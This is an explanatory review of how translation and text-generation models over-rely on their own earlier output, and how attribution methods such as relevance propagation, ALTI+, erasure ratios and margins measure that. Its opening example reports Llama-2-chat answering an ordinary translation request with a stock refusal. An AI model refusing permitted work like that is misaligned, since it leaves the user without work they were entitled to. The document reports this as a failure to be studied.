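# Over-reliance of text generators on their own earlier output, and whether reducing it makes them more faithful to their input

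## What does a model draw on when it chooses the next word?

Most neural systems that translate, summarise or answer questions write their output one word at a time, choosing each word based on both the input and the words they have already written. A translation has to convey what the input means and nothing else, and translation researchers have long suspected that models give too much weight to their own earlier output.

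*Paying More Attention to Source Context* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a clear example of a model relying too much on its own earlier output. Llama-2-7B-chat, a chatbot model from Meta with seven billion parameters, was asked to translate a Chinese sentence that means "We just want you to honestly and sincerely say Sorry". It wrote "Sorry, I'm just an AI and I cannot lie to you." The first word may well have come from the Chinese, which does mention an apology. The rest is a stock English chatbot refusal, which happens to begin with the same word.

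The team then applied an attribution method, which divides the credit for each output word among the words the model had read. The model drew heavily on its own "Sorry" through almost the entire reply, and rather little on the Chinese words it should have been translating. The team built its test sets by picking sentences on which the model drew unusually little on the input, so the examples show what the failure looks like but not how common it is.

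### The source and the prefix

The *source* is the input to which the output must be faithful, here the Chinese sentence. The *prefix* is the output the model has already produced when it makes its next choice. Some papers call it the target-side context or target history. Models read and write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Output is *unfaithful* when it contradicts the source or adds something the source does not support, even if it reads well. Many papers call unfaithful output a *hallucination* when it is also fluent, but their exact definitions differ. In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) count a translation as a hallucination if it is at least partly fluent and its content is unrelated to the source.

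At every step the model computes

$$p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the source, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the output, and $y_{<t}$ is every output token before that position, in other words the prefix. The vertical bar means "given". The whole expression is the probability that the next token is $y_t$, given the source and the prefix. The model works this out for every token in its vocabulary, and a search procedure then selects one, often the most probable. The probability of a complete translation $y$ of length $T$ is the product of these steps:

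$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Removing the source $x$ from the first formula leaves $p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$, the formula of an ordinary language model, which continues a text without a source. Miao, Meng and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Prevent the Language Model from being Overconfident in Neural Machine Translation* that every translation model contains a language model. This component keeps the output grammatical. According to the paper, when it dominates, the output is a fluent sentence that omits part of the source or ignores it entirely.

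Some reliance on the prefix is healthy. A writer can complete "Thank you very" with "much" without consulting a source. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, found that the source has less influence as a translation gets longer. They expected this because a longer prefix leaves less doubt about which source words to use next and gives the new word more existing text to fit. Reliance on the prefix becomes a problem when the model uses it to choose a word that only the source can determine. For example, "We found" can be followed by "him", "her", "it", "nothing" and many other words in English.

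### Two ways of connecting a model to its source

The older design for neural translation is the *encoder-decoder* model. One network, the encoder, turns the source into a series of vectors, and another, the decoder, writes the output. In the Transformer, the architecture behind most of the systems discussed here, the decoder uses self-attention to consult the prefix and cross-attention to consult the encoder's vectors. Each kind of attention takes a weighted average over tokens, with weights that add up to one. The cross-attention weights cover only source tokens, so a long prefix cannot take any of that weight away from the source.

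Llama 2 and most other large language models are *decoder-only*. The instruction, the source and the prefix form a single sequence, and one set of attention weights covers all of it. More weight on the prefix therefore leaves less for the source, which also makes up a smaller share of the sequence with every token the model writes. Zhang and colleagues' zero-shot prompt even starts the reply for the model with a phrase introducing the translation, so the prefix contains English before the model has generated any tokens.

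Zhang and colleagues attribute failures like the "Sorry" reply to the missing cross-attention. This is plausible, but it cannot be the full explanation, because encoder-decoder models have cross-attention and fail in a similar way. Voita and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which translation models, while hallucinating, directed almost all of their cross-attention to punctuation and the end-of-sentence marker, which say little about the source's content.

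### What training teaches about the prefix

How a model comes to weigh the two kinds of evidence depends on its training, and a short German sentence from Wang and Sennrich is enough to show the procedure. The source is "Wir haben ihn gefunden" and the human reference translation is "We found him". Treating each word as one token, training sets the model four small exercises:

1. Given the source and an empty prefix, predict "We".
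2. Given the source and "We", predict "found".
3. Given the source and "We found", predict "him".
4. Given the source and "We found him", predict the end of the sentence.

During training, the model learns to predict each token after the correct reference prefix, never after its own output. If it prefers "They" in the first exercise, training corrects it, and the second exercise still begins with "We". The textbook *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) traces this method, called *teacher forcing*, to Williams and Zipser in 1989.

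When a model is in use, it has no reference translation, so its first word becomes the prefix for its second choice. Wang and Sennrich trained a model on German and English medical texts, then gave it a German sentence from outside that field, about finding someone. It produced "Do not pass it." At the second step, the model's input was the German sentence and the English prefix "Do". Its training included no such pair, because every prefix there was the opening of a reference translation of the source beside it. The training texts did presumably include many medical warnings that begin "Do not".

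In training, the model sees only correct prefixes, but in use it must work from its own. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) call this mismatch *exposure bias* in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) explain in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* that an early mistake goes back in as input and puts the model in a situation it never met in training, which makes further mistakes more likely.

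Even without that last effect, small error rates add up over a long text. If a model errs with probability $\epsilon$ at each token, it produces $L$ tokens without an error with probability $(1-\epsilon)^L$. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) calculate in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that a one per cent error rate gives a more than 86 per cent chance of at least one error in 200 tokens. That figure is too high for translation, because the formula assumes a single right answer and most sentences have many acceptable translations.

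Researchers still use the concept of exposure bias. *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) calls it a standard issue in models that consume their own predictions, and *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) measures it in models that handle both images and text, where a small model learns to imitate a larger one. On 1,000 held-out examples with answers of more than 100 tokens, the researchers summed the differences between the two models' probabilities at each token, once with correct prefixes and once with the small model's own. The total was higher with the small model's own prefixes, and the gap widened with length. But both figures are running totals, so the gap would widen even if the extra difference per token were constant. The measurement therefore shows that the small model does worse on its own prefixes, but not whether it gets steadily worse as it goes along. Wang and Sennrich acknowledge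 that the practical harm of exposure bias is disputed.

Exposure bias concerns wrong prefixes, but the correct prefixes that teacher forcing supplies may also do harm, because they can make the next word too easy to guess. The standard training objective penalises the model by $-\log p$ for each correct token, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it. Imagine a training pair whose English side is "Thank you very much", and a model that predicts English well but ignores the source. It might give "much" a probability of 0.95 after "Thank you very", for a penalty of about 0.05, which is the most that using the source could save. At the first position, where the prefix is empty, the same model might give "Thank" a probability of 0.02, for a penalty of about 3.9. These probabilities are invented, but the arithmetic is general. Training therefore pushes the model strongly to use the source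 where the prefix gives little clue to the next word, but only weakly where the prefix makes that word easy to guess. In ordinary prose, much of a sentence can be guessed from its beginning.

Translation models learn to rely on their own earlier output before they learn to use the source, because the earlier output is the easier clue. Voita (2021), in *NMT Training through the Lens of SMT*, had an English-to-German model translate "six months of construction works, that's brutal" at successive stages of training. At first the model repeated the most frequent German token, then it produced frequent pairs and triples, then strings of common phrases. Words related to the source appeared only after that. The model later learned to translate, so this sequence is evidence that relying on earlier output is easier to learn, but a finished model need not still depend on it in the same way.

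A model does get stuck on some tasks. Bachmann and Nagarajan built a puzzle in which several paths lead outwards from a central point and the model must list the steps of the one path that ends at a given goal. Under teacher forcing, every step after the first is trivial because the model is given the correct previous point and can look up and copy the only connection leading onwards. They call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's involuntary cues. Only the first step requires working out which path reaches the goal. The model can get all the later steps right by using the cheat, so it learns nothing from them about the route as a whole. Two quite different architectures failed the puzzle, even on new examples of the same kind they had trained on.

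Bachmann and Nagarajan stress that this failure is different from the accumulation of errors during generation. Checking the output and backtracking could help a model that has learned good predictions and only occasionally makes mistakes, but not a model that learned a shortcut, because it has no better predictions to return to. Their puzzle is an extreme case, though. In translation, the source keeps providing information that the prefix lacks, such as "him" in "We found him", and a model that never learned to use it would score badly from the start.

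### Fluent errors, and the scores that may miss them

Another of Wang and Sennrich's examples shows why such errors deserve special attention. The source, "So höre nicht auf die Ableugner", tells the listener not to heed those who deny the truth. The model with the medical training translated it as "Do not drive or use machines." A second version of the model, trained differently, wrote "Do not apply to dleugner", ending with a mangled piece of the German word for "denier". Both are wrong, but a reader who knows no German can immediately see a problem with the second and has no reason to suspect the first. Wang and Sennrich prefer the second, which is at least an attempt to cover the source.

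Automatic scores do not necessarily reflect that preference. The oldest in common use is BLEU, which counts how many word sequences, usually of one to four words, a translation shares with a human reference, and lowers the score if the translation is too short. It runs from 0 to 100. BLEU takes little computation, but it does not assess meaning, so "We managed to locate him" would score poorly against "We found him". It also does not track hallucination closely. In Wang and Sennrich's tests on unfamiliar kinds of text, one model scored a point higher than another (11.2 against 10.2) but did not hallucinate less often (33 per cent of cases against 29).

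COMET is a trained model that predicts the rating a human would give a translation. A multilingual network converts the source, the translation and the reference into vectors, and another network turns these into a score (*Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task*, 2020). In *COMET* (2020), Rei, Stewart and colleagues trained versions on three kinds of human judgement and reported closer agreement with human raters than any earlier metric had reached. Because COMET takes the source as input as well as the reference, it at least has the information needed to detect that a translation is about something else. Specialist opinion has moved towards COMET. *COMET-poly* (2025), which proposes a newer metric of the same family, cites the results of a 2022 comparison whose organisers put "Stop using BLEU" in the title.

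Zhang and colleagues compared BLEU and COMET with human annotation of unfaithful translations and found correlations of 0.96 and 0.89, somewhat against that trend. They computed these from only five systems, on 100 sentences, and the systems differed widely in quality. The result is some evidence that either score can rank very unequal systems, but much weaker evidence that either can judge a single sentence or rank two systems half a point apart.

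The "Sorry" reply leaves two questions open. The first is whether relying on the prefix causes a model to write something unfaithful. It may, but the model may also rely on the prefix because it could not interpret the source, in which case the reliance is a symptom. The second is whether making a model depend less on what it has already written makes its output more faithful, and how much of the fluency that the prefix provides would be lost.

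## How can reliance on the source and on the prefix be measured?

Showing that a model relies too heavily on its own earlier output requires a way to measure that reliance. Total cross-attention to the source can't provide one, because in an encoder-decoder model it is always one, whether the source determines the next word or hardly affects it. Researchers have therefore built other measures. Relevance propagation and ALTI+ divide a prediction into contributions from each token the model has read. Erasure methods measure what changes when a word is deleted, and the margin compares the translation model with a language model that never sees the source.

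### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Voita and colleagues adapted layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015 for computer vision. The method starts from the score the model gives its most probable next token. It treats this score as a fixed amount of credit, or *relevance*, and passes it backwards through the network until all of it rests on the input tokens. The total has to stay the same from layer to layer, a requirement known as the conservation rule:

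$$f = \dots = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_i R_i^{(1)}$$

Here $f$ is the model's score and $R_i^{(l)}$ is the relevance of unit $i$ in layer $l$, with layer 1 as the input.

Conservation fixes the total, but many ways of dividing it would satisfy the rule. Suppose unit $j$ holds relevance $R_j$ and several units in the layer below feed into it. Let $z_{ij}$ be what unit $i$ adds to unit $j$, that is, its activation multiplied by the weight of the connection. The alpha-beta rule separates the positive additions from the negative ones and gives unit $i$

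$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j \left( \alpha \, \frac{z_{ij}^{+}}{z_j^{+}} + \beta \, \frac{z_{ij}^{-}}{z_j^{-}} \right), \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1$$

where $z_j^{+}$ and $z_j^{-}$ are the positive and negative totals. Voita and colleagues set $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, so that only units which pushed $j$ upwards receive credit. Take an invented unit with relevance 1 and three inputs that add 3, 1 and −2. Under their setting the inputs receive 0.75, 0.25 and nothing. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both at one half they would receive 0.375, 0.125 and 0.5, and the largest share would go to the input that worked against the unit.

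Voita and colleagues rejected the half-and-half setting because the resulting heatmaps did not show patterns they considered reasonable. That is weak support for a choice that affects every later number and discards negative contributions to a unit at each layer. The alpha-beta rule also fits only the parts of the network that add up weighted inputs. For other parts, such as the softmax step that turns raw attention scores into weights, the team used a linear approximation.

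In an encoder-decoder model, relevance travels down through the decoder, and at each decoder layer some of it crosses into the encoder and continues to the source tokens. The remainder ends on the prefix. Since none of it disappears, the team could scale the total to 1 and write, for each step $t$,

$$R_t(\text{source}) + R_t(\text{prefix}) = 1$$

At the first step there is no prefix, so the source share is 1 by definition. A source share of 0.7 at a later step means that the method assigned 70 per cent of the relevance to source tokens. It does not mean that the word would become 70 per cent less likely without the source, because the method does not test the model with the source removed. The share also cannot show whether the model used the source and the prefix both strongly or both weakly.

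The source share also changes with position in the sentence, so Voita and colleagues used test sets of 1,000 sentence pairs in which all sources had the same length and all translations had the same length, for example 20 tokens and 23 tokens. The source share dropped sharply at the end-of-sentence marker, where the model has little left to translate. It was generally higher in models trained on more data, over a range from one million to 30 million sentence pairs. One would hope to see both results from a sensible measure, although neither proves that the individual numbers are right.

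### ALTI+

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, worked in the opposite direction. Their method, ALTI+, follows the tokens forward and estimates how much of each one ends up in the vectors of the next layer. An attention block produces each output vector $\tilde{x}_i$ by adding together one transformed vector $T_i(x_j)$ for every token $j$ that it reads, plus a constant. ALTI+ gives token $j$ more credit the closer its vector lies to the finished sum:

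$$c_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{\max\left(0,\ \lVert \tilde{x}_i \rVert_1 - \lVert \tilde{x}_i - T_i(x_j) \rVert_1\right)}{\sum_k \max\left(0,\ \lVert \tilde{x}_i \rVert_1 - \lVert \tilde{x}_i - T_i(x_k) \rVert_1\right)}$$

The double bars denote the size of a vector, measured here as the sum of the absolute values of its entries. A token gets the highest possible credit when its vector equals the whole output, and none when its vector is at least as far from the output as the output is from zero. Dividing each token's credit by the sum over all tokens makes the contributions add up to 1.

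For the cross-attention block, ALTI+ also counts the *residual*, a vector that bypasses the block and is added to what the block takes from the encoder. The residual carries information from the prefix, and its contribution is the prefix's share in that layer. To combine layers, ALTI+ multiplies the contributions along each path through the network and adds up the paths. If a decoder has two layers that each take 0.3 from the encoder and 0.7 from the residual, the source share after the first layer is 0.3. The second layer adds 0.3 of its own and keeps 0.7 of the first layer's 0.3, so the source share becomes 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51, which leaves 0.49 for the prefix.

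To check the contributions, Ferrando and colleagues compared them with 508 sentence pairs in which people had marked the words that correspond. The error rate was 38.8 per cent in the layer that usually tracks such correspondences best, against 47.7 for raw attention weights and 41.4 for the best earlier method they tried. They acknowledge that this test is imperfect. A model may use a source word that no human would link to the word it is writing, and a faithful measure should still include that word's contribution.

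Raw attention failed the test partly because it puts so much weight on the source's end-of-sentence marker, which made almost no contribution according to ALTI+. In nearly every layer, the more attention the marker received, the more the residual contributed, so attending to the marker seems to be how a model ignores the source and relies on the prefix. This helps to explain why hallucinating models attend so heavily to such markers, since all their cross-attention goes to the source even when they use hardly any information from it.

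ALTI+ leaves out the feed-forward network that follows attention in each layer, and it stops before the final step that turns the last vector into probabilities. It can therefore show what contributed to that vector, but not why "him" got a higher probability than "her". Relevance propagation can at least start from the score of a particular word.

Zhang and colleagues applied this kind of analysis to Llama 2 by summing the contributions of the source tokens. The prompt also contains an instruction, which is neither source nor prefix. If the total includes the instruction's contribution, the source share can fall without the prefix share rising.

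A high share does not guarantee good translation either. *Context-Aware or Context-Insensitive?* (2024) used a related method, ALTI-Logit, alongside erasure on five language models that translated whole documents. It measured how much credit went to the antecedent, the earlier noun that a pronoun refers to. By both methods, that share was lowest in the two models that translated best.

Dividing the credit at a single step also hides where the prefix came from. When a model writes "him" after "We found", some of the credit goes to "found", but the model wrote "found" because the German sentence contained "gefunden". Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace such indirect influence. They record the credit each generated token gives to everything before it, discard negative values, scale the rest to add up to 1, and store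 the results in a matrix $A$. The total influence, direct and indirect, is then

$$Y = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. On Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models working through problems in several steps, this improved existing attribution methods by up to 40 per cent on average.

Followed to the end, this scheme assigns all the credit to the prompt and none to the prefix. Even the chatbot's "Sorry, I'm just an AI" would trace back entirely to the Chinese sentence and the instruction around it. The graph therefore cannot measure over-reliance on the prefix, but it does show that a prefix share of 0.6 cannot mean that the model invented 60 per cent of what it wrote.

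### Erasure and the TSSR

Erasure needs no theory of how credit moves through a network. The researcher removes one word and records how far the probability of the next word changes. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Hallucination in Simultaneous Machine Translation*, applied it to systems that start translating before the source sentence is complete. For a word $w$ in either the source or the prefix, its relevance to the next token $y_t$ is

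$$R(y_t, w) = p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}, \text{ with } w \text{ erased})$$

where $x$ is the part of the source that the model has read so far. Zhong and colleagues erase a word by cutting its connection to the network. They then take the largest effect on each side, ignoring plus and minus signs, and divide one by the other to get the *target-side to source-side relevance ratio*, or TSSR:

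$$\text{TSSR}(y_t) = \frac{\max_j |R(y_t, y_j)|}{\max_i |R(y_t, x_i)|}$$

Suppose a model gives the next word a probability of 0.60. Erasing the most important source word lowers this to 0.45, a change of 0.15. Erasing the most important prefix word instead lowers it to 0.15, a change of 0.45. The TSSR is 0.45 / 0.15 = 3, so the most important prefix word had three times as much influence as the most important source word. A ratio of 1 means the two had equal influence.

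Unlike a share of relevance, each of these numbers comes from actually intervening on the model. Their ratio is easier to misread. Changes of 0.003 and 0.001 also give a TSSR of 3, even though both are negligible. And because the formula ignores signs, a source word that made the model less likely to write $y_t$ counts the same as one that made it more likely.

Taking the largest effect of a single word causes a more serious problem when several words carry the same information. In "Die Königin lachte, als sie ihn sah" ("The queen laughed when she saw him"), both "Königin" and "sie" indicate that the translation should use "she". Suppose the probability of "she" is 0.60, and that it falls to 0.57 when either word is removed and to 0.10 when both are. The largest effect of a single source word is then 0.03. If the largest effect of a prefix word is 0.15, the TSSR is 5, even though removing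 both source words lowers the probability by 0.50. Redundancy in the prefix makes the ratio too low instead, and in this example "queen" in the English prefix also points to "she".

One way to keep any single word from deciding the result is to disturb the whole source or the whole prefix at once. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, added random noise to the vectors of all the source tokens, left the prefix unchanged, and measured how much the output probability varied over many attempts. They then added noise to the prefix and left the source unchanged. The drawback is that the researcher has to choose how much noise to add.

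Tests that delete or replace words give the model inputs unlike those it trained on, so some of the change in its output may come from the unusual input rather than the missing word. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines attribution scores as faithful only if they predict the effect of changing the input, and if the changed inputs are similar to those in the training data. By this standard, gradient-based methods, which estimate the effect of tiny changes, fail the first condition, and methods that delete or replace words fail the second.

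The second condition matters for any remedy that blanks out prefix words during training. A model trained this way will be less affected when a tester erases a prefix word, so its TSSR may fall partly because it was trained with blanks, and only partly because it makes more use of the source.

### The margin

Miao and colleagues compare two models. They subtract the probability that a language model gives a token from the probability that the translation model gives it:

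$$\Delta(t) = p_{\text{NMT}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - p_{\text{LM}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

The margin lies between −1 and 1. A large margin means that the source has made the token much more likely. Miao and colleagues treat a small margin as a sign that the translation model may just be continuing its own text. They make an exception for words such as "the" or "a", where a small margin is normal because the preceding words often make them predictable.

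The exception covers more cases than that, and a small margin can also have causes unrelated to the prefix. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Next token | With the source | Without it | Margin | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "him" after "We found" | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 | The source decides the word |
| "much" after "Thank you very" | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.02 | The prefix is enough, and the word is right |
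| A rare surname | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | The translation model has not learned the name |
| A word with no basis in the source | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.30 | The reference translation is wrong |

The case in the last row arises because Miao and colleagues calculate the margin for the words of the reference translation, which are not always the words the model would choose. In 100,000 Chinese-English training pairs, the average margin was 0.33, and 12.45 per cent of tokens had negative margins. Some of these came from faulty data. One Chinese sentence about twins with very different characters was paired with an English sentence asking how someone's mother had kept the peace between two men. More than half of the English tokens had negative margins, because the translation model correctly gave the English sentence a low probability. This sensitivity to bad data is useful in the training objectives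 that Miao and colleagues went on to build from the margin, but it causes errors when the margin is used to measure reliance on the prefix.

The subtraction also depends on which language model supplies the second probability. Researchers cannot isolate the language model inside a translation model by removing the source, so Miao and colleagues trained a separate one to approximate it. This model has the same design as the translation model's decoder, but without cross-attention, and it shares the translation model's word vectors and output layer to keep the two similar.

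In an earlier measure of this type, Ma, Li and Koehn compared a translation model with a second decoder that could not see the source. Voita and colleagues had already objected that two networks may give the same answer for different reasons. For example, a translation model might derive "much" from the German "vielen Dank", while the language model predicts it from "Thank you very". The margin would be close to zero even though the translation model relied on the source.

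For that word, relevance propagation might give the source a substantial share, while erasing "very" might still produce a high TSSR. The scores would conflict even if all were computed correctly, because they measure different things: how credit was divided between the source and the prefix, what one deletion changed, and how much the source improved a guess that was already good.

### Recent tests of attribution scores

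Relevance propagation can assign different credit to the inputs of the same function, depending on how the network groups the operations. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a function that multiplies 2, 3 and 4 to get 24. A common propagation rule for multiplication splits the credit equally between the two factors. If the network computes (2 × 3) × 4, the inputs receive 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), they receive 12, 6 and 6. Erasure gives the same result for both versions, since setting any input to zero lowers the output by the full 24. However, those three effects add up to 72, so they cannot be treated as shares of the output.

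The team then scored words in film reviews with BERT, an older language model that they had trained to judge whether a review was favourable. On single sentences, scores from a recent form of relevance propagation correlated only 0.22 with erasure. A version that does not pass relevance through the softmax step reached 0.52, but on longer reviews the two correlations were similar, at 0.25 and 0.26. Voita and colleagues used different rules on a different kind of model, so these figures do not apply to their results, but their method also has to approximate the softmax step.

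Low agreement with erasure is not necessarily a fault. You and colleagues also removed words cumulatively, in order of importance, to check how well each ranking separated the words that mattered from those that did not. Both forms of relevance propagation did slightly better than erasure on single sentences and much better on full reviews, where the gaps were 6.36 and 6.75, compared with 3.14 for erasure. This is likely due to redundancy, because single-word erasure gives a low score to each of two words that provide the same evidence, and long reviews contain many such words.

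Relevance propagation has also done well elsewhere. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) tested several methods on models of gene activity, some built from the language models Gemma 2 and Pythia, by masking the genes each method ranked highest. Relevance propagation performed best on every architecture. It has also become easier to apply. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents a version that handled all but one of 31,465 operations across 15 models, including one from the Llama 3.2 family.

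Testing the scores is about as hard as producing them. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) examines a popular test that blanks out words at random, keeps high-scoring words more often, and checks whether the model's predictions stay similar. On film reviews with a Llama model, random scores achieved 0.132 on this test, while the standard gradient methods achieved about 0.09. The random scores were higher on average, so the test kept about 80 words for them and only about 20 for the gradient methods.

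When Huang and Chan made every attribution method keep the same number of words, most methods beat random scores only if more than half the text remained. They could not tell whether the methods had ranked the top words wrongly or the models needed more context to do the task. They did not test ALTI+ or relevance propagation, but their result is a reason not to trust any attribution score for a large language model without checking it.

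A prediction can also come from what the model learned in training, rather than from the source or the prefix, which complicates measurement. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models on a set of cybersecurity texts. They then tested the models on 1,987 questions, each with three passages from those texts and three that the models had not seen. After this training, three of the four attribution methods gave lower scores to passages in the context. Agreement between the rankings from before and after training was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement. When the scores were used to guess which passages a model had been trained on, the best method was right 52 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for chance.

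*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) reports a related difficulty with short biographies. Deleting the sentences that seemed to matter had a limited effect because the models could write plausible text from memory. Methods that divide all the credit among input tokens cannot assign any to memory. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) even leaves out the network's bias terms, which are the same for every input, on the grounds that they contain nothing specific to a particular input.

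Trinh and colleagues count the lower scores as a failure, since the passages still support the answers. The scores could also be considered right, because a model that has learned a fact depends less on a passage that states it. A passage can support an answer even if the model doesn't rely on it. For example, a model that has memorized a German proverb and its English equivalent may need only the first few words of the source, so erasing the rest would leave the translation unchanged and still correct.

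## Do models lean on the prefix more when the source is limited?

*Simultaneous translation* systems, like live interpreters, begin translating after receiving only part of the source. If having less of the source makes a model rely more on its own earlier output, the effect should appear in these systems.

### The wait-k rule

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *STACL*, introduced the schedule that most studies of the problem use, known as *wait-k*. The model reads $k$ source words, then alternates between writing one word and reading one. By the time it chooses output word $t$ it has read

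$$g(t) = \min(k + t - 1,\ |x|)$$

source words, where $|x|$ is the length of the source. Until the source runs out, the model has always read exactly $k$ more words than it has written.

German often puts the verb last, which makes this hard. The table shows what a model has read by the time it must write each word of "We found him", the translation of "Wir haben ihn gefunden".

| Next word | Wait-1 | Wait-2 | Wait-3 |
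|---|---|---|---|
| We | Wir | Wir haben | Wir haben ihn |
| found | Wir haben | Wir haben ihn | the whole sentence |
| him | Wir haben ihn | the whole sentence | the whole sentence |

Only the wait-3 model has read "gefunden" before it has to produce the verb. The other two must produce the verb without it, and "Wir haben ihn" could just as well continue with the German for "seen", "invited" or "forgotten".

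Ma and colleagues trained their models on truncated sources so that they would learn to guess words they had not yet read. One model, translating a German sentence about Congress failing to agree on a course of action, wrote "agreed" three words before the German verb arrived. It had already read the reflexive pronoun "sich", which the verb "einigen" (to agree) requires, so both the source and the prefix supported the guess. Bilingual speakers checked 100 German sentences for each setting and found that the model had guessed 4.5 per cent of its words at $k = 3$, 26 per cent of them correctly. At $k = 7$ it guessed only 0.6 per cent, 60 per cent of them correctly.

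Losing the end of a source sentence may matter more than the number of missing tokens suggests. Voita and colleagues found that in English-French models given the full source, the last content word, the final punctuation mark and the end-of-sentence marker influenced the translation as a whole more than other source tokens did. This result depends partly on the method, since ALTI+ attributed almost no influence to the end-of-sentence marker.

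### Hallucination rates in wait-k models

Zhong and colleagues suspected that a model with too few source words relies on the prefix instead, and hallucinates as a result. They trained encoder-decoder wait-k models on 160,000 German-English sentence pairs and tested them on 7,000 more. They also trained models on about 359,000 Chinese-English pairs. They counted an output word as hallucinated if it aligned with none of the source words the model had read so far, and used Awesome-align to align the words automatically. The hallucination rate is the percentage of output words that are hallucinated.

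| | $k=1$ | $k=3$ | $k=5$ | $k=7$ | $k=9$ | Full sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 31.28 | 22.57 | 18.58 | 16.41 | 15.21 | 11.50 |
| Chinese to English | 33.96 | 25.31 | 23.22 | 21.84 | 20.73 | 19.43 |

For every output word, Zhong and colleagues then computed the TSSR, which is the ratio of the largest effect of erasing one prefix word to the largest effect of erasing one source word. Hallucinated words clustered at high ratios, while other words were more common between 0.8 and 1.2, where the prefix and source have about equal influence. The share of hallucinated words rose with the ratio, and it rose more steeply when $k$ was small.

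Under wait-1, the models also gave hallucinated words a lower average probability than other words (0.40 compared with 0.61). The figures were almost the same on a sample of sentences from the training data (0.41 and 0.65), so these words were not easy to predict even in sentences the model had trained on. One would expect this if the available source does not determine what the word should be.

### Guesses that count as hallucinations

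The formula printed for this metric contradicts its description. It marks a word as hallucinated if the word aligns to no source word at position $t + k$ or later, and those are the words the model has *not* read. Deng, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Simultaneous Machine Translation with Monolingual Data*, from whom Zhong and colleagues took the metric, print the same inequality beside a correct verbal definition. It may have come from Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Simultaneous Translation by Incorporating Pseudo-References with Fewer Reorderings*, who use it properly in a different formula, one that identifies guesses. With the sign corrected, the definition is

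$$H(t) = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \{(s,t) \in a \mid s < t + k\} = \varnothing, \ \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

where $a$ is the set of aligned pairs and $s$ is a position in the source. The reported rates must follow the corrected version. A full-sentence model has no unread words, so the printed formula would give it a rate of 100 per cent, and the actual figure is 11.50.

Even the corrected definition counts right guesses as hallucinations. If a wait-2 model writes "We found him", the translation is perfect, but "found" aligns only to "gefunden", which the model had not read, so one word in three counts as a hallucination. This could inflate the rates a great deal. Guo, Zhang and Feng (2023), in *Simultaneous Machine Translation with Tailored Reference*, measured how many words in human translations of German news align to a source word that a wait-k model would not yet have read. The share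 was 28.17 per cent at $k = 1$, 8.68 at $k = 3$ and 0.49 at $k = 9$. Some of those words also align to a word already read, so the metric would not count them, but a wait-1 model that reproduced the human translations exactly would probably still have a high hallucination rate.

Real models rarely guess that well. In the human check by Ma and colleagues, correct guesses made up only about 1.2 per cent of German-to-English output at $k = 3$ (26 per cent of 4.5 per cent). For the same setting, Zhong and colleagues report a hallucination rate 11 points above the full-sentence rate. Ma and colleagues also trained on nearly thirty times as much data, which should have made their models better at guessing. Correct guesses therefore seem to explain little of the excess at $k = 3$. They may explain more at $k = 1$, which the human check did not include.

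Chen and colleagues' original metric avoids the problem by counting only words that align to nothing anywhere in the source. By that measure, the rate for Chinese-to-English models rose from 5.8 per cent at $k = 9$ to 8.4 per cent at $k = 1$, an increase of 45 per cent. The corresponding increase in Zhong and colleagues' results is 64 per cent. The comparison is rough because the texts and alignment tools differ, but it indicates that a shorter source leads to more words with no basis in the source sentence.

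### Why the link with the prefix is partly built in

The connection between hallucination and TSSR is less secure, because both depend on whether the model has received the same source word. Suppose a wait-2 model gives "found" a probability of 0.10. Erasing any of "Wir", "haben" and "ihn" changes this by at most 0.02, and erasing "We" from the prefix changes it by 0.04, so the TSSR is 2. With the full sentence, suppose the probability is 0.85. Erasing "gefunden" lowers this by 0.70 and erasing "We" lowers it by 0.07, so the TSSR is 0.1. In these invented figures, the prefix has a larger effect in the second case. The TSSR is higher in the first only because "gefunden" has not arrived, which is also why the metric labels "found" a hallucination.

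Even if a model used every available source word perfectly, its hallucinated words would therefore still cluster at high TSSR. This clustering would be strongest at small $k$, where unread words cause more of the hallucinations, so the steeper rise that Zhong and colleagues observed at small $k$ is not independent evidence either.

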